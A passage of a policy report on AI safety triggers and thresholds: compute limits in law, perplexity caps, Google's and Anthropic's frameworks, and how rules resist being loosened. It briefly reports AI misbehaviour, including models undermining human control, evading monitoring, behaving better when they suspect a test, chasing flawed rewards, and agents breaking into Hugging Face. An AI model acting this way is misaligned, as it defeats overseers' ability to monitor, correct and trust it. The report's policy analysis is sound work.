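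The same revision weakened the policy on misalignment. According to METR's comparison of the policies, version 3.0 had critical capability levels for misalignment. Version 3.1 has none that concern misalignment alone. Instead, it has a tracked level for a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google will regularly assess the risks of a model at this level, including those from its use inside Google, but requires a safety case only at critical levels.

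Whether this counts as a redefinition depends on how close any Gemini model was to the threshold in April 2026, and the framework contains no test results. The kinder interpretation is that Google kept the serious consequences for abilities that could cause severe harm, and set up a regular check at the point where misalignment first becomes a concern. But Google moved a loss-of-control threshold from the higher category to the lower one while models were improving quickly, and drew little attention to the change. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that this was the only version without a press release. Google instead added a passage to the page that had announced the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). The reviewers thought the update improved the framework overall, but found its new governance section thin and the framework still reliant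 on Google's internal judgement.

A model reaches the lower of Google's two thresholds for AI research if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google doesn't put a number on "substantially", and the indicator lags because the acceleration must already have happened. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. Google may judge both thresholds using evidence about its own pace of research, which leaves outsiders with the same difficulty that METR had at Anthropic.

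A company can more easily deny that it has crossed a vague threshold, but a vague threshold can also be easier to cross. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was a factor of 1.9, just short of the doubling in Anthropic's policy. The same estimate would probably have met the threshold as Google words it, because it would be hard to argue that progress at nearly twice the old rate was not substantially faster.

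## Compute thresholds in AI law and proposed shared limits

Lawmakers can avoid arguments over words like "substantially" by choosing a countable indicator. AI laws in Europe and the United States have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These operations accumulate steadily during training, so a model crosses a compute threshold at a particular moment, and its developer usually knows well in advance when that will happen.

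This solves the problem of gradual crossing, but the risk below a fixed threshold grows over time. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to produce a model of the same ability, so more capable models fall under the threshold every year. The water authority would have a similar problem if silt were filling its lake. A gauge reading of 300 metres would still be accurate, but the lake would hold less water at that height each year.

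### What the laws require

| Rule | Line, in operations | What follows | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | $10^{25}$ | The developer notifies the European Commission, assesses and reduces the model's risks, secures it and reports serious incidents | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or member states object |
| US executive order (2023) | $10^{26}$ | The developer reports its safety tests and security measures to the federal government | The Commerce Secretary, until the order's repeal in 2025 |
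| California's SB 53 (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Large developers publish a safety framework; all covered developers publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical incidents | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | The state legislature |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that line or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.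 The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved. Under the Act's timetable, the duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaches began a year later.

President Biden's order of October 2023 set a separate, lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump rescinded the order on returning to office in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to any model approaching the threshold.

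California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, Illinois has also enacted a law about safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these laws requires a developer to pause. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the aim of SB 53 as producing evidence that later policies can draw on. On 18 November, the California governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

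A disclosure law can still miss important incidents. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold depends on what happened, not on compute. For example, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

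### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. His explanation was that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the same post includes a forecast that even a developer that put no limit on its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above $10^{26}$.

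Anthropic is still subject to California's SB 53, which applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, one model above the line. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Its revenue is above 500 million dollars a year, which also makes it a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework.

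However, several of the duties apply only to models that are themselves above the threshold. As the law is worded, Anthropic would not have to publish a report when it released a Claude model trained with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, even if that model were the best in the world. It also would not have to tell the state about an incident that involved only that model. Anthropic's own Risk Reports cover all its deployed models, but that is company policy, which it can change on its own. A new company that never trained a model above $10^{26}$ operations would have no duties under the California law, however capable its models were. Such a company could exist if Kaplan's forecast is right.

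The disclosure matters less in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower and applies to each model separately, so the same Claude model would be well above it. California counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines also count those used to generate synthetic training data, so a model could have a higher count in Europe than in California.

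The LessWrong post is about international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, more clusters are large enough to be dangerous, and inspectors would have to find more of them.

### Moving the line

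Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the line for large developers should drop to $10^{25}$, according to 机器之心. How long that would help depends on how fast training methods improve. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of $k$ each year, a tenfold cut in the line makes up for

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln k}$$

years of progress. That is about 2.1 years if the requirement falls to a third each year, and one year if it falls to a tenth. After that the lower line would be as loose as the old one had been.

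The main objection to a lower line is that it would cover the wrong companies. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, whom Trump had chosen as an AI adviser, attacked a draft federal bill that set the line at $10^{25}$ and that he attributed to Anthropic. Sacks predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This is plausible because computing gets cheaper, and an amount that only the largest companies can afford today may be within a start-up's budget in a few years.

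Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. A threshold meant to cover only the few leading companies should rise as the whole field advances, while one meant to cover any model able to cause a catastrophe should fall, because a start-up could later build what only the leaders can build now. SB 53 is meant to do both, since it defines catastrophic risk by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage but exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. An exemption based on revenue addresses much of Sacks's complaint without raising the compute threshold, although it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

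In 2022 the CDC loosened its threshold for mask advice because infections had become less dangerous. A given number of operations now produces a more dangerous model, so the same reasoning supports lowering compute thresholds. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to pass a new law to change the number. The rules that Congress and the Polish parliament rewrote would have been stronger if they had been harder to amend. But a compute threshold that is hard to amend goes out of date, so the European Commission's power to revise its threshold without a new law is an advantage.

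### Limits on how well a model predicts text

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different indicator on 22 November. Large language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly they do this on text kept out of training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

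Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A better model has a lower loss. If a model gave the right token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in three places, its loss is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Its perplexity, $e^L$, is 4, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

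Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" on perplexity and other measures, and to cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. In this report's terms, each limit would be a cap with a condition for lifting it. The case for using loss is that it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and, unlike a benchmark, stays informative once models get nearly every question right. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, which is when a model may begin to behave dangerously.

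OpenAI published its own figures to start the process. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to these figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the recent rate continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in $(0.732 - 0.70)/0.156 \approx 0.2$ years, or ten or eleven weeks. A limit at 0.70 would therefore have to be agreed by about February 2027. The estimate is rough, partly because OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code.

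The figures also bear on an older worry about compute thresholds. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) warned that laws had been tied to pretraining just as it seemed to be stalling and companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Caputo was right about the period up to late 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly lower than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. But pretraining then improved faster than ever, so a lawmaker who stopped considering it in 2025 would have regretted that within a year.

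### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, and published Anthropic's curve in reply. One objection is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
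|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the much more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Pachocki had already listed this weakness, so the two disagree mainly about how much it matters.

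The losses of 0.279 and 0.902 in the table cannot be compared, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different test texts and developers also split text into tokens differently. A single numerical limit therefore cannot yet apply to all developers. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily build a shared test.

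Another objection is that loss would be easy to manipulate. Companies normally want good scores, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look worse than they are. They could change how fast the model learns at the end of pretraining, or have it learn something other than predicting the next token. A worse pretraining loss would barely affect sales if reinforcement learning made up the difference. A company would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower a capability score. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Whenever a Z came next in the test, $p_i$ would be zero and the loss infinite, even if the model were otherwise very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it much harder to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick or an honest experiment.

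Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards the more dangerous approach of giving a smaller model far more reinforcement learning, in which any flaw in the rewards can teach it to chase scores. His evidence is an automated test for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. Four recent Claude models, from the smallest to the largest, scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. This is weak support, as Kaplan partly acknowledged, because there are only four models and the largest was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the test. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve as well. Nobody knows yet which effect is larger.

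Larsen and colleagues warn that under most limits on AI progress, companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could advance rapidly if the limit lapsed. Medicare's formula had a similar flaw, since each postponed cut made the next one bigger. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be worth having because it would gain time, and they would prefer one that also restricted research into better algorithms.

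### Several measures at once

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, which 机器之心 lists: a general capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and the share of that research in which humans still take part. Together they cover more of the risk than any one of them alone. The closer a measure comes to what people fear, the harder it is for outsiders to check.

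An inspector could check compute from records of chips and running time, without access to the model. Public estimates of Claude's compute, made without such records, were wrong. Checking a loss figure requires the pretrained model and someone able to spot manipulation. Anyone can run benchmarks on a released model, but not on the unreleased models that matter most. The speed-up of research is the hardest to check, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

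Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* plans for people from several organisations to have access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. These evaluators could do much of this checking, but somebody would still have to decide when a limit had been reached. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki did not name an adjudicator. Without one, the companies bound by the limits could also rewrite them, as they can their own safety policies.

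Combining measures also requires a rule for when they disagree, as they would have over o3 and GPT-4.5. If crossing the threshold on any one measure were enough to stop a company, it would gain nothing by manipulating its loss alone. If a company were stopped only after crossing the threshold on every measure, it could avoid the limit by manipulating its loss. A committee that weighed all the measures would rely on the kind of judgement that compute thresholds were supposed to replace.

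Kaplan also supports a pause of some days between finishing a new frontier model and using it for AI research, to leave time for safety tests. This rule has the simplest indicator of all, because a training run either has finished or hasn't. Anthropic has already slowed down without waiting for an agreement. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and spend the time on alignment and on protecting its models' weights. Like OpenAI's pause in September, the delay was discretionary.

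## Which features help a trigger hold, and which AI rules have them

Anthropic chose to delay its next training run, so it can also choose when the delay ends. A trigger takes away some of that choice, and rule-makers can add features that make the trigger harder to abandon. The historical evidence about these features is thin because the twenty rules are a small, hand-picked sample and the features tend to occur together. The Swiss heating-fuel levy, for example, had most of them, so nobody can tell which one kept it going.

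### Automatic consequences and small steps

The Swiss levy, the American budget cuts of 2013 and Medicare's payment formula all had consequences that took effect automatically. Whether each rule held depended on how easily the people who disliked the consequence could act together. The Swiss levy rose on schedule even after a lost referendum. The 2013 cuts took effect because Republicans and Democrats wanted different replacements and could not agree on a law to replace them. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted to cut doctors' fees, so Congress passed 17 laws to override the Medicare formula.

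A company's senior managers are a small group who can meet in private and agree within a day, so an automatic consequence would probably restrain them less than it restrains a divided legislature. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all let management decide how to respond when a capability threshold is crossed. OpenAI does automatically stop training jobs that reach the internet, but that rule is not tied to a capability threshold. The duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply by law as soon as a developer's count of operations passes the threshold.

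The drawback of a self-executing consequence is that it takes effect even when it has become foolish. In 2012 Medicare's formula required a 27.4 per cent cut in physician fees, which almost nobody would have defended on its merits.

Small steps make a trigger easier to carry out. Arizona accepted its water cuts in stages and Cuadrilla accepted 18-hour halts, while New York dropped its rule 11 days after closing every school at once. But a modest consequence doesn't guarantee that a trigger will hold. Congress let a 4.8 per cent cut to doctors' fees through, then cancelled a 4.4 per cent cut a year later. Steps can also be too small to help, as the Colorado River states found in 2022.

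OpenAI's framework has two steps, and the second is a halt to development. In August 2026 the company carried out that halt piece by piece, as if the rule had more stages. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) had already proposed a way to add such stages, by replacing broad capability thresholds with "precursory capabilities", the component skills that a model needs before it becomes dangerous. A developer could attach a modest safeguard to each component and would then have less to do when the last one appeared. Google's alert thresholds give a similar early warning, but so far they require only an assessment and a plan.

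### Who decides, and on what number

The American savings and loan regulator and WHO both had their own reasons to delay declaring that a threshold had been crossed. An assessor who loses nothing by making the declaration does not have this motive. Under Germany's federal emergency brake, the national public health institute published the figures, and the restrictions took effect whether or not state leaders agreed.

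Declaring a crossing does not ensure that anyone acts on it, though. Germany's Expert Council promptly reported the transport sector's excess emissions, and the transport ministry did little. Ministers often set fishing limits in the north-east Atlantic above the levels scientists advise. An independent assessor helps prevent crossings from going undeclared but has little effect on waivers.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest of the AI rules because the European Commission can designate models itself. Otherwise, companies assess themselves and invite reviewers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research speed, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mostly for analysing data. METR therefore depended on Anthropic for access but not for money. Brinsa quotes METR's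 view that Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

Using an outside assessor has drawbacks too. The assessor has to see commercial secrets that could help rivals go faster. It may also raise too many alarms if false ones do it no harm, just as a company that is harmed by every alarm may raise too few.

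A trigger also holds better when its indicator is hard to adjust, which is the case only if the people who dislike the consequence do not control how the indicator is calculated. Cuadrilla could argue about whether a tremor counted, but not about its size, because the British Geological Survey published its own readings. Poland's debt ratio was also published, but the state cut it by changing the pension system.

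Training compute mostly meets this condition, but capability thresholds written in words do not. Pistillo collects complaints that these thresholds are too loose. One is that observers could reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's first framework. The British government had recommended thresholds precise enough that several observers with the same information would agree. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies such as ISO, the international standards organisation, define the dangerous component skills so that every company could refer to the same list. A company could then no longer reword a definition on its own, but it could still stop using the list.

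Choosing a number because it is easy to check has its own dangers. According to a 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, the Grok developer xAI had set two numerical limits for its models. They were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, so a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have met the second limit. According to the comparison, xAI had not tied either limit to a specific threat or safeguard.

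### An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

A trigger also needs a rule for doubtful cases. New York had one, which decided the outcome on the day the average was exactly 3.00. WHO did not, and it declared phase 6 late. A clear rule isn't sufficient, though. South Korea stayed at Level 2.5 after the weekly average had passed 800.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the company's private risk report of August 2026. Consider two rules for such a case:

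- Act when the best estimate reaches 2.
- Act unless the evidence excludes 2.

Under the best-estimate rule there is no crossing, because 1.97 is less than 2. The exclusion rule requires a measure of uncertainty. METR did not publish one for this figure, but its main benchmark estimate of 1.9 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty around 1.97 is in proportion, the interval runs from about

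$$1.97 \times \frac{1.5}{1.9} \approx 1.6 \quad \text{to} \quad 1.97 \times \frac{2.8}{1.9} \approx 2.9$$

which includes 2, so there is a crossing. The same estimate and the same threshold give opposite answers.

The exclusion rule produces more false alarms, and the interval can be used to estimate roughly how many. For values above the best estimate, the table uses an assumed bell curve that fits METR's upper limit.

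| Best estimate | Chance that the true factor is 2 or more | Best-estimate rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 3% | No crossing | Crossing |
| 1.5 | 8% | No crossing | Crossing |
| 1.7 | 23% | No crossing | Crossing |
| 1.97 | 47% | No crossing | Crossing |
| 2.0 | 50% | Crossing | Crossing |

If 100 companies halted development on an estimate of 1.97, about 53 would have done so before the true factor reached 2. If they halted at 1.36, where the exclusion rule first applies, about 97 would have done so before the factor reached 2. The real uncertainty is wider, because METR's interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. A wider interval would make the exclusion rule apply even earlier.

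These rules rest on different judgements about which mistake is worse. By the earlier formula, declaring is right when the chance of a crossing is above $F/(F+D)$, where $F$ is the harm from a false alarm and $D$ the harm from a missed crossing. The best-estimate rule acts at 50 per cent, which is correct if the two mistakes are equally bad. The exclusion rule acts at 2.5 per cent, because half of the 5 per cent outside the interval lies above it. That is correct only if a missed crossing is 39 times as bad as a false alarm, since $D/F = 0.975/0.025 = 39$.

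For a duty to keep records and write a report, 39 seems reasonable, since a needless report does little harm, but it is harder to justify for a halt. A sensible rule could require light precautions at a 10 per cent chance of a crossing and a halt at a 50 per cent chance. A false alarm also does less harm in a gradual crossing than in most others, because if the pace keeps rising, the company has only acted early.

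Under the exclusion rule, doubt counts against the company, which gives it a reason to measure well but also to claim more precision than it has. Someone else should therefore calculate the interval. The rule would have required Anthropic to declare the crossing in August, when its private report put the factor just below 2. Anthropic declared it in November, nearly three months later.

Anthropic's written policy covers only part of the problem. According to Zinner, the threshold counts as crossed if AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. But Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling itself, which leaves open how sure the company has to be. In practice, both Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra acted when they could not rule out a crossing. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to "apply safety margins to account for uncertainty",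 as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. A margin has the same effect as acting when a crossing can't be ruled out, since a threshold of 2 with a margin of 0.5 requires action at 1.5.

### Protecting the rule from its owners

None of the twenty rules seems to have barred its owners from loosening it as the threshold approached, so the evidence for such a ban is indirect and comes from cases where one would have mattered. Sweden's parliament softened its pension cut after learning how large it would be, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it. Poland is a partial test because its 60 per cent debt cap is in the constitution, which is hard to amend. Parliament worked around the cap by changing what counted as debt. A ban on changing only the number would have failed there, so it would have to cover the indicator and the consequence as well.

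The American mask advice of 2022 is the best counterexample to a complete bar on changing a rule once its threshold has been crossed. Most counties were still above the old threshold when the CDC replaced it, so a bar would have kept outdated advice in force. A delay seems better. Changes that tighten the rule could take effect at once, while changes that loosen it would wait, for example, three months and would not apply to a crossing that had already happened. Under this approach, the Colorado River states could still have made their cuts larger in 2019. The drawback is that a mistaken rule would stay in force three months longer.

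No company framework described here has such a delay. Google's even allows the company to move an alert threshold after a model has reached it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and to justify any material change within 30 days, but leaves them free to make the change.

An escape clause works best when using it requires something, such as a public explanation and an end date. The EU's clause for downturns had an end date, unlike the improvised suspension of 2003. But people will not use a demanding clause if there is an easier way out. Congress mostly bypassed the exemptions written into its pay-as-you-go act. Canada escaped its Kyoto penalty by leaving the treaty. Instead of using the clause in its 2024 policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

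OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three companies'. A company with a real emergency may lose days making its case under a demanding clause, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is an unexplained exception.

The next table shows which features the AI rules had in early December 2026.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
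| Self-executing consequence | No | No | No | Yes, as legal duties | Yes, as legal duties |
| Small steps | Most measures apply without a crossing | Two levels | Alert, tracked and critical levels | One line | Heavier duties for larger firms |
| Assessor who does not pay | Outsiders review, the company decides | No | No | Commission can designate models | No |
| Indicator hard to adjust | No | Partly, with a fixed base year | No | Yes | Yes |
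| Rule for doubtful cases | Partial | In practice | Early alerts | Developer must rebut the presumption | Little doubt about a count |
| Bar on loosening | No | No | No | Developers cannot change it | Developers cannot change the number |
| Costly escape clause | Not needed without a pause | Yes | Weak | Yes, the Commission must agree | None |

The laws have more of the protective features, but crossing their thresholds mostly triggers assessments, safeguards and reports. OpenAI's halt is the most severe consequence in the table, and its main protection is the escape clause.

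### How AI differs from the historical cases

An AI company that pauses may lose customers and staff to rivals that carry on, a risk a water authority does not face when it cuts deliveries. This makes AI triggers harder to honour than most of the historical ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed safety standards could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba in 2025. The closest historical parallels, climate treaties and shared fisheries, are among the weaker cases.

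Companies' behaviour suggests that rivals matter somewhat less to their decisions than they claim. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models by 30 November, without any agreement from rivals to do the same. OpenAI had paused alone in the summer and autumn. These stops were short or partial, so they do not show that a company would accept a long one.

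Competition can also help. Dario Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

The second difference is that a company can rewrite its own rule overnight. Poland's parliament took nine days to suspend its debt trigger, which was fast for a legislature, and the public could watch. The ease of rewriting makes redefinition the most likely way for an AI trigger to fail. It also lets a company correct a bad rule quickly, and OpenAI has used that freedom to tighten its controls since July. On balance it weakens triggers, because outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw at will.

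The officials and companies that honoured the historical triggers already had the means to do so, but an AI developer may reach a threshold and find that the required safeguard does not exist, as Anthropic found with security against the most capable states. The developer then has an incentive to weaken the requirement it wrote. A rule can avoid this by requiring something the company will certainly be able to do when it reaches the threshold, and the only action always available is to stop. Stopping is also the most expensive option, which strengthens the case for earlier, cheaper steps that get the safeguards built in time.

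AI also changes faster than debt or reservoirs. If measurement errors stay the same size, faster change shortens the period when it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed, but Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's fieldwork at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If progress was running at twice the old pace, the company's models improved as much in that time as they previously would have in 22 weeks. An annual review suits Lake Mead but would be far too slow for AI.

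Missing a crossing is also more dangerous when change is fast. The Frontier Model Forum selects risks for these frameworks partly because the harm could be sudden or irreversible, whereas New York could reopen its schools. This danger and the possibility that AI progress speeds up further progress both support a more cautious rule for doubtful cases than most governments have used. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

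A better indicator could recover some of the lost time. Cotra estimates that AI must make researchers' labour roughly four to nine times as productive before overall progress doubles, because experiments also need computing power. A trigger set at a fourfold gain in productivity would therefore give warning before one set at doubled progress. But productivity gains are difficult to measure, and the main public evidence so far is an informal staff poll, which METR treated as very loose.

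### The case for goals and reports

Anthropic's current approach relies more on public goals and regular risk reports than on triggers, and there is a serious argument that this works better, because work on a goal can start before anyone proves a crossing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all its bug-bounty participants together. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success. It finished on 6 October, five weeks before it declared the threshold for AI research crossed. Under a rule triggered by that crossing, the work would have started much later.

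Reports can also reveal things that a trigger would not. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits having been wrong to doubt the reports, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it had no duty to disclose, including an eleven-month gap in its weapons filters. Advocates can add that the broadest pauses of 2026 were discretionary, and that a company that fears no automatic penalty has less reason to hide how close it is to a threshold.

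A bad report may have no consequences. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding about automated research, and the policy attached no consequence to that criticism. The public also learned of the filter gap fifteen months after it opened and four months after Anthropic had closed it. Mowshowitz assumes in his praise that the company is not leaving out the worst. A company can also choose goals it expects to meet, and Anthropic's archive covers goals it has "meaningfully modified" as well as those it has completed. Germany's transport ministry also had public targets and yearly reports, but it kept missing its limits.

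Goals and reports are therefore good for producing evidence and preparing safeguards, but they don't oblige anyone to use them. Amodei seems to accept part of this. He calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but his outline for legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), as well as risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies. Those speed limits would need a threshold, an indicator and an assessor, like any other limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a further proposal, on the pace of research, that Anthropic has promised.

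The two approaches can also work together. Pistillo proposes that developers make a safety case at set milestones and choose safeguards based on how much confidence it provides. Each of Anthropic's risk reports could end with a formal finding on whether a threshold had been crossed. A written rule would cover doubtful cases, and an outside assessor's opinion would appear beside the finding. The report would then set a date for the decision, as the August forecast does for Lake Mead.
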